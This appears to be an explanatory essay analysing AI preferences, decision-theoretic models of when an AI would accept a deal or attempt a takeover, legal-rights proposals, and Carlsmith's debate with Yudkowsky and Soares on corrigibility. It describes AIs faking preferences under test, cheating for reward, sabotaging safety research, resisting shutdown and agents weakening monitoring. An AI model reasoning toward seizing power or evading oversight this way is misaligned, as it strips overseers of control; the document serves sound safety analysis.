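Fitted utilities help predict what a particular model will choose in situations like those in the test. A company that lets an AI agent pick its own jobs from a list could measure its preferences and expect the tedious jobs to pile up. It would need to repeat the measurement for each new version, because preferences can differ between versions. Claude Sonnet 4, which often named consciousness as its favourite subject, also made it the main topic in 72% of open-ended conversations with a copy of itself. For Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, the figure was below 5%. Mythos 5 had a stronger preference for creative and narrative tasks than Claude Opus 4.8.

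Models' aversion to harmful tasks is a safer assumption than most, because researchers have detected it with several methods. Models avoided such tasks when they could choose, wrote worse entries when a harmful cause would benefit, and favoured the harmless side of the coin in Marks and colleagues' test. These results don't show that every model has this aversion, or that in the middle of a long task it would outweigh a strong reason to do harm.

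Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Wang and colleagues think this is less of a problem for their experiments, because it is far from obvious which choice would make a model look good. For example, a preference for crossword clues over Roman numerals is unlikely to alarm anyone. But it is obvious how a well-behaved model should respond to a harmful request, so a model with bad goals would have a reason to fake a preference for avoiding such requests, which is the preference with the most evidence behind it.

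## How much do conclusions about danger and bargaining depend on the values assumed?

We can't infer how much an AI system would risk to get more resources just from knowing that it prefers more to fewer. Suppose people offer an AI a lasting deal in which it gets 1% of all resources to use as it likes and leaves people in control of the rest. It can accept, or try to seize everything and get nothing if it fails.

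### The deal or the gamble

An AI choosing between a deal for 1% of all resources and a gamble that yields either everything or nothing will gamble if its chance of success is greater than the utility of the deal divided by the utility of everything. If its utility is linear in resources, everything is worth 100 times as much to it as 1%, so it gambles whenever its chance of success is above 1%. If its utility is the square root of its share, the deal is worth 0.1 and everything is worth 1, so it gambles only when its chance is above 10%. If 1% satisfies it fully, it never gains by gambling.

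The AI also has to trust people to keep their side of the deal. The last column of the table shows what happens if the AI thinks there is a 20% chance that they will break the deal and leave it with nothing.

| How the AI values resources | Gambles if success is likelier than | The same, if it trusts people only 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% is too little to be of any use | 0% | 0% |
| Linear | 1% | 0.8% |
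| Square root | 10% | 8% |
| 1% is worth half as much as everything | 50% | 40% |
| 1% satisfies it fully | Never | 80% |

All five AIs could want the same thing, such as paperclips, and differ only in how much they care about having more once they have some. Distrust of people's promises makes little difference to the linear AI, which would gamble on a small chance of getting much more anyway. It matters most to the AI that is easiest to satisfy, so if people break their promises, they lose the chance of peace with AIs that would otherwise have kept it.

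These AIs are hard to tell apart while they are weak. If an attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, all but the first accept the deal, so their good behaviour doesn't show what they will do when their chances improve.

An impatient AI also has more reason to take the deal. Suppose the linear AI would have to wait ten years to gain anything from a takeover. If it values each year's resources at 90% of the previous year's, its threshold rises from 1% to about 3%. At 70%, the threshold is 35%, and at 60% the AI never gambles.

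An AI that cares only about finishing a task belongs near the bottom of the table. If it has a 99% chance of finishing under human control, it has no reason to try to seize power unless it is at least 99% sure the attempt would succeed. The same is true of an AI that wants a high score on its present task. But an AI that wants the highest possible total score over all future time belongs in the linear row, because more computers would always let it add to the total.

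*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) works out how impatience affects an AI's choice between confronting people and accepting a constant risk of shutdown. The AI earns one unit of reward per step, and at each step there is a fixed probability that people will switch it off for good. If it instead removes their control, it loses that step's reward and whatever else it loses in the fight, but then runs undisturbed forever.

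Suppose the risk of shutdown is 1% per step and the AI values each step's reward at 99% of the previous one's. Cooperating is then worth about 50 units of reward and running undisturbed is worth 99, so the AI will fight if it would lose less than about 49 units by fighting. If it values each step's reward at only 90% of the previous one's, cooperating is worth 9.2 units and fighting is worth at most 9, so it cooperates even if the fight itself would use up no reward.

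Saklakov concludes that a capable, far-sighted AI will choose confrontation unless people align or constrain it. But the model assumes that a takeover always succeeds. If a failed takeover left the far-sighted AI with nothing, it would need a chance of success above 51% to choose confrontation, even if fighting itself carried no penalty. The result also depends on the risk of shutdown. If that risk were zero, cooperating would be worth 100 to the AI and fighting 99, so the same AI would cooperate even without caring about people. The model represents an aligned AI by giving it a very large penalty for confrontation, so its finding that aligned AIs don't fight follows directly from that assumption.

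### Can legal rights improve the deal?

If an AI fights because it expects people to switch it off, people could try to give it something better to expect. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose doing this through law. They start from the fact that companies now own the AI systems they make. If an AI's goals overlap with the company's by 40%, the company has every reason to replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80%. The AI has reason to resist, which gives people reason to try harder to stop it. Salib and Goldstein argue that the two sides are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace.

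In an example with made-up numbers, each side gets 3 if both keep the peace and 1 if both attack. If only one side attacks, it gets 4 and its opponent gets 0. Each side does better by attacking, whether its opponent keeps the peace (4 instead of 3) or attacks (1 instead of 0), so both attack and get 1 each.

Threatening AIs with punishment would not help much, since an AI that already expects to be switched off has little more to lose. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a right not to be switched off would be enough. People could not credibly promise to respect it as AI systems grew more powerful, and it would benefit AIs only by making people worse off. They propose that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. Courts could not enforce a contract between humanity and AI not to destroy each other, because the victim of a breach would no longer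 exist to sue. But they could enforce billions of small contracts, such as one in which an AI might supply a cancer treatment in return for computing time.

Suppose such trade adds 5 to each side's payoff when both keep the peace, raising it from 3 to 8. Betraying a peaceful opponent is worth only 4, so peace is now the better choice if the other side is peaceful. Attacking is still the best reply to an opponent who attacks, so each side must also expect the other to keep the peace. The 4 for a successful betrayal is a guess about what the AI values. If the AI valued it at 100, trade would have to add more than 97 to make peace worth more than betrayal.

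In the earlier gamble, trade makes the deal larger. If trade left the AI with 30% of all resources instead of 1%, the linear AI's threshold would rise to 30% and the square-root AI's to 55%. This is a large improvement but would not restrain a linear AI that was confident of winning. An AI that cared only about the next few days would get little from the long-run gains that Salib and Goldstein emphasise, but equally little from long-run conquest.

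The proposal also assumes that people will have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that this could remain true even if AIs became better than people at every job. An AI that can earn $1,000 an hour designing chips is better off paying a person $50 for two hours of bookkeeping than spending an hour doing it itself. This shows that trading with people can be better than ignoring them, but an AI considering violence would compare trade with taking what people own.

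A reader in an online discussion of *AI Rights for Human Safety* asks whether sufficiently capable AIs with property rights would soon own everything. If so, people could lose control without violence, and this would count as a success in a model that measures only violence.

Another worry is that rights would make it illegal to switch off a dangerous AI. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) replies that courts already balance rights against one another, and that existing law poses no substantive obstacle to an off-switch for an AI with rights. The off-switch would preserve some of the threat that the deal was meant to remove, but legal procedures could allow shutdown only after serious misconduct. The risk of shutdown could then be close to zero for a peaceful AI and stay high for a violent one, whereas Saklakov's AI faces the same risk however it behaves. The AI would have to trust the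 procedures and have aims it could pursue within the law.

### Wanting in a behavioural sense

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Count AIs* that AIs can respond to fines or contracts whether or not they really want anything. They use words like "want" only "in a purely behaviorist sense". Even bacteria change course towards food and away from toxins. An AI agent that tries another method when the first becomes too expensive will also respond to a fine that makes its goal harder to reach, even if it doesn't fear losing money or enjoy having it.

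This is enough to justify many predictions about small incentives, but not to tell which of the table's five rows an AI belongs to, because an agent in any of them might avoid a $1,000 fine. How far ahead the goal reaches also matters. An agent whose only goal is to finish a program by Friday has no reason to worry about losing money in a lawsuit next year.

Incentives also have to reach the right agent. Arbel and colleagues imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna always gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty. If both twins are happy as long as either gets what she wants, Anna will gladly confess to everything so that Betty can carry on. Copies of an AI raise the same problem. If copies of a model share one goal, ending a single conversation is hardly a loss to them. If each conversation has its own goal, preserving the model's weights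 does nothing for a conversation that has ended.

Arbel and colleagues propose companies owned by people and run by AIs. These AIs would need the company's money and computing power, so they would share control only with AIs that had the same goals. Companies that let in AIs with different goals would waste their assets and fail. The surviving companies would behave like single agents with coherent goals, and courts could fine them or close them down. But AIs that care only about today's task have no reason to protect a company's assets for next year, so the proposal suits AIs with longer-term goals. Those AIs also have the most to gain from power.

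Arbel and colleagues consider the objection that an AI could behave well while building up wealth and turn on people later. They answer that wealth inside the legal system is easier to monitor and confiscate than wealth gathered secretly, and that AI companies that profited from trade would want to stop a rogue one. The second reply holds only if most of these companies prefer their share of a peaceful world to a share in the takeover.

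### Cheap wishes

A 2026 proposal, more modest than legal rights, is that developers should give AI systems whatever they want when developers would give up very little by doing so, as long as nobody catches the systems undermining human control. For example, an AI may have learned in training to want a high score for each task. Developers lose almost nothing by giving it the score. If they instead punish it whenever they catch it cheating to get the score, they may teach it to cheat more carefully.

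The proposal compares such wants to hunger, which is not a sign of bad character but would lead most people to steal if they had no other way to eat. An AI that already has what it wants is in the last row of the table, and would attempt a takeover only if it thought the attempt was more likely to succeed than developers were to keep their word. Developers could test for such wants by having the AI choose between a certain reward and a lottery for a larger one.

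Suppose 90% of an AI's utility comes from getting full marks and 10% from controlling resources. If developers guarantee full marks unless they catch it misbehaving, it gets 0.9 by cooperating and 1 by successfully seizing everything, so it needs a 90% chance of success to make the attempt worthwhile. If it previously got full marks only half the time, it needed just a 45% chance, so the guarantee makes it much safer in this respect. But its marks no longer depend on how well it works. When nobody can check what it does, its desire for resources determines its behavior, and it may sabotage safety research that would limit its power later. If it wanted to be helpful instead of to control resources, the same guarantee could make its research more honest.

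The AI might also stop trying hard once it had its reward, or hide its goals in case developers tried to train them away. An AI far more powerful than people could become so sure of winning a conflict with them that accepting a deal would seem riskier, even if people kept their promises.

### Bargaining with agents nobody will meet

Some models extend cooperation to agents too far away to communicate with. One is *evidential cooperation in large worlds*, or ECL, which relies on the idea that a very large universe may contain many agents who reason much as we do. If I choose to help someone with different values, my choice is evidence that distant agents in similar positions will choose to help people with mine. The argument applies only to those who care about what happens in those distant places. *Implications of ECL* calls this having "universe-wide values".

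*Implications of ECL* treats evolved aliens and misaligned AIs separately because a modeller has to know what each group wants and how closely its decisions match ours. Aliens probably have minds more like ours than AIs do and face more similar decisions, so our choices are better evidence about theirs. Even so, the notes say it would be surprising if ECL implied that we should give the values of random aliens, or of random AIs, more than half the weight of our own. The notes can offer only basic guesses about what aliens want, such as more space rather than less. Misaligned AIs may not care about distant places at all, or may not accept ECL's reasoning.

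An AI that did accept it might spare humanity as a favour to distant agents, but only if some of those agents specifically wanted civilisations like ours to survive. Someone who assumed that all advanced minds share an interest in cooperation would miss this condition.

### From strange motives to a worthless future

In these models the AI's motives are an input. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that we know enough about the motives of future AIs to predict disaster. In November 2025, Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, set out the central argument of their book roughly as follows:

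1. AIs that developers build with anything like current techniques will have a tangle of strange drives that happened to produce highly rewarded behaviour in training.
2. The world that such an AI wants most will be basically worthless by human standards.
3. A superintelligent AI with such drives will be able to take over the world and shape it to fit them.
4. If developers build superintelligence with such techniques, it will therefore take over and create a world that is basically worthless to us.

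Yudkowsky and Soares's argument also requires that the AI want more than it could easily get in a deal. They argue that among a huge number of complicated preferences, "at least one is likely to be open-ended". If so, the AI could always satisfy that preference slightly better by using a little more matter and energy, even after satisfying all the others.

The second premise rests on an older claim, that human value is *fragile* under extreme optimisation. This means that a utility function can agree closely with ours about ordinary choices and still lead to a terrible result when a powerful agent pursues it as far as possible. Suppose an AI has 100 units of resources to divide between making people happy and keeping them free. People care about both, and they value the result at the square root of happiness times freedom. The next table shows how AIs with different utility functions would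 divide the resources.

| What the AI maximises | Happiness | Freedom | Value to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same thing as people | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.6 × √happiness + 0.4 × √freedom | 69 | 31 | 46 |
| 0.6 × happiness + 0.4 × freedom | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Happiness alone | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The AI in the third row agrees with people that more happiness and more freedom are both good. If it could only choose between small improvements to both, people would rarely notice a difference. With full control, it puts all resources into whichever it values slightly more per unit, and people end up with nothing they value. The AI in the second row uses the same weights but has diminishing returns to each, and people get 92% of the best possible result. So value is fragile to some errors and not to others, and an AI that lacks an essential value can be disastrous whatever form its other values take.

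Carlsmith accepts for the sake of argument that human value is fragile, but finds the theoretical case for it underdeveloped. If small errors always ruined the result, two people with slightly different values would each create a world that the other found worthless, and the same might be true of one person at 20 and at 60. He agrees that AIs differ from people far more than people differ from one another, and that this difference is important. But he adds that some values are clearly not fragile. Someone who mainly wants to avoid suffering could be content with many different worlds, and an agent that cares even a little about what others want will leave something for them.

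Yudkowsky now puts less weight on such near misses. In a comment that Carlsmith quotes, he expects current techniques to get parts of an AI's utility function roughly right in training, but he expects the function's maximum outside training to be far from where developers hoped.

### Odd motives that could still be safe

Carlsmith first questions whether AI motives will be as strange as the argument supposes. Pre-training gives a network human concepts such as honesty early in its development. The network can have a concept without being motivated by it, but one it already has can more easily become part of its motives. Like Pope, he contrasts this with natural selection, which could not give our ancestors motives based on a concept they lacked.

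Carlsmith calls a motive "human-like" if it uses human concepts, whether or not people actually have that motive. An AI that wanted to maximise paperclips, in the ordinary sense of "paperclips", would therefore have a human-like motive. This part of his reply is about whether developers can aim a system at the concepts they mean, and it does not show that the system will be kind.

A commenter doubts that a network will keep human concepts just because it learns them early. Llama 3.1 405B trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, which the commenter compares to 20,000 years of non-stop reading. If a stranger concept predicted the text slightly better than a human one, a network would have plenty of time to switch to it. This is possible, but people who use human concepts wrote the training text, so those concepts should often predict it well.

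Carlsmith also asks people to learn from both good and bad behaviour. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot behaved bizarrely in 2023, many people took it as evidence that aligning AI is hard. Those people should also count the far better behaviour of most later assistants, often in situations unlike those in their training, as evidence against that view. When models have deceived people or resisted shutdown, they have mostly done so for understandable reasons, such as finishing a task or protecting harmlessness. Carlsmith had seen no especially worrying case of an AI going rogue to pursue a strange long-term goal. The OpenAI agents that weakened monitoring in October 2026 were also working on ordinary tasks.

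Another commenter replies that Yudkowsky and Soares expected AIs to behave well at this stage, so good behaviour is little evidence against their theory. An AI that wants only reward will work well while it can't escape control and may stop when it can. The reply is consistent, but then current good behaviour can't support the theory either, and there are few ways to test it before AIs become dangerous.

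In the main part of his reply, Carlsmith grants that AI motives may be quite strange but denies that disaster follows. The argument for disaster is about what Yudkowsky calls a *sovereign* AI, one that people would trust to shape the whole future without accepting correction. Such an AI would need almost perfect values, and even one with perfect values would have reason to take over, since it could then do more good. Carlsmith thinks developers should aim for AIs, often called *corrigible*, that follow instructions and reject options for rogue behaviour, such as resisting shutdown or seizing power.

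Carlsmith describes an AI's choice about whether to go rogue using four factors, which also apply to the gamble at the start of this section. *Satisfaction* is how much the AI likes its best peaceful option, and *ambition* is how much it wants the power it could gain. *Failure aversion* is how much it minds a failed attempt, and *inhibition* is how much it dislikes the attempt itself. For the linear AI, satisfaction is the 0.01 it assigns to the deal, and ambition is the 1 it assigns to getting everything.

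| What is added to the linear AI | Gambles if success is likelier than |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1% |
| Failure is as bad as half of everything is good | 34% |
| Any attempt is as bad as half of everything is good | 51% |
| Both | 67% |

This calculation is the same whether the AI wants paperclips or poetry. A single open-ended preference is enough to give the AI some ambition, but it is enough to start a takeover only if gaining power takes almost no effort or risk. Carlsmith thinks Yudkowsky and Soares assume without justification that power is this easy to get, especially for AIs of intermediate ability, whose options people can still restrict. He adds that an AI with strange motives may not have many of them, since it might care only about some odd version of reward.

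Developers might also make AIs ambitious on purpose, because customers want agents that can pursue goals for months or years. Carlsmith takes this more seriously than the idea of ambition arising by accident. But he points out that a company has little commercial reason to build an AI that cares about all the galaxies forever. Many useful jobs, such as monitoring other AIs, need no long-term goal at all. An AI could also work hard for ten years to make a profit because it was told to, and stop when the instruction changed.

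### Honesty and its near neighbours

Inhibitions of the kind Carlsmith wants concern actions, not their results. Someone who refuses to lie isn't trying to reduce the number of lies, so she may refuse to lie today even if that will lead her to tell five lies next week. Similarly, an AI could reject an action because it breaks an instruction, even if obeying will lead to its shutdown and so to less obedience later.

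Carlsmith thinks that such inhibitions can tolerate error better than long-term goals can. He imagines one AI that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that produced the same behaviour in training. The two will disagree about some strange cases, as two honest people would. That doesn't mean the second AI will lie to seize power. Even if it tried to choose the most schmonest action possible, the result might be odd without being an attempt to take over the world.

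Image classifiers illustrate his point. They can be fooled by small changes to a picture that wouldn't fool a person, so they evidently don't recognise cats as we do. Yet they identify most new pictures of cats correctly. Deciding which actions break an instruction is more like recognising a cat than like creating the most catlike image possible, which would rely on the machine's concept of a cat in an extreme case.

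The comparison is reassuring about occasional mistakes but less so about large numbers of them. An AI that rejected 99.9% of its opportunities to seize power would have only about a 37% chance of rejecting all of a thousand independent ones. Carlsmith agrees that the standard has to be radically higher than for image classifiers. He hopes that if a few copies of an AI went rogue, people could use the many obedient ones to help contain them. That wouldn't work if all the copies failed in the same situation.

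### Difficulties with the reply

Carlsmith concedes that an AI pursuing a long-term goal will tend to look for ways round its inhibitions. If it refuses to lie, it may find a way to take over without lying. People call this the *nearest unblocked neighbour* problem. In the last table, the 51% threshold falls back to 1% if the AI finds a route that its inhibition doesn't cover and that has no other drawback for it. A more capable AI will have more such routes, even if its idea of honesty is exactly ours.

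The inhibition also needs the right strength. If it is too weak, a large enough prize will outweigh it. If it is absolute, the AI may become obsessed with the tiniest chance of breaking it and stop being useful. An AI might also build a successor that lacks its inhibitions, or come to understand the world so differently that its old concept of lying no longer applies. An advanced mind may also tend to want to pursue its own goals, however carefully developers have taught it to serve.

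Strange motives make some of these problems worse, because people find it harder to predict how an unfamiliar concept will apply in a new situation. Such motives could also lead an AI to pretend to be obedient until it had enough power. Carlsmith says his argument offers no extra comfort about this, and he calls relying on superhuman AIs with strange drives "extremely dangerous".

One critic says the people who coined "corrigible" meant an AI that would not look for such loopholes at all. In Carlsmith's version, the AI's planning works against its inhibitions and may overcome them as the AI grows more intelligent. The critic thinks people follow norms because they take pride in doing so, whereas AI training mostly rewards results. The critic would prefer an AI whose main goal was to keep the people in charge of it empowered, since its planning would then support human control. But developers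 would have to define that goal well, and a slight mistake could bring the fragility back.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligent AI will constantly face situations radically unlike its training, because it will be more intelligent and have more options. Carlsmith replies that developers could increase an AI's abilities only where it has no chance to go rogue, and test it at its new level before giving it more freedom. They could also keep training it on a random sample of its real work, so that it could not tell which cases they would check. These precautions are reasonable, but developers must be willing to take them. As another commenter observes, Yudkowsky and Soares are worried about what happens if *anyone* builds superintelligence, so one careful company would not be enough.

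### Random or worthless?

Whether an AI's goals are dangerous is a separate question from whether they are good. An AI that wanted one box of paperclips would add nothing to the world and threaten nobody, while an AI that wanted to end all suffering might seize power to do it. People who have the paperclip maximiser in mind can easily confuse the two questions, and conclude both that an unaligned AI would take over and that a future under its control would have no value.

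People who object to this point out that a goal can look pointless and still matter to whoever has it. A luxury watch is not obviously more worth wanting than a paperclip, but getting the watch may make someone happy. If AIs were conscious and enjoyed making paperclips, a world full of such AIs could contain a great deal of happiness. On another moral view, satisfying their preferences would be good even if they felt nothing. People who value particular things, such as friendship or the survival of humanity, would still see such a world as a terrible loss.

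The objectors also doubt that unaligned AIs would have random aims, since developers train them on human text. They add that human control wouldn't guarantee a good future either, because people spend most of their resources on themselves and their families. The usual answer is that good outcomes mostly happen because someone tries to produce them. Even a small group of people who deliberately created happy lives could do far more good than a civilisation of AIs that produced some happiness by accident. That answer assumes that few unaligned AIs would also try to create happy lives.

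How much influence you should expect to lose if an AI takes over depends on which value systems it might have. Suppose there are a million possible value systems, and people hold a thousand of them, including yours. Under human control, each of the thousand gets an equal share of influence over the future, so yours gets a thousandth. If a single AI takes over with a value system drawn at random from the million, the chance that it shares yours is one in a million, and your expected share is a thousand times smaller. But if training on human text ensures that the AI's values are drawn from the thousand that people hold, your expected share is still a thousandth, though the risk is greater because you would probably get nothing.
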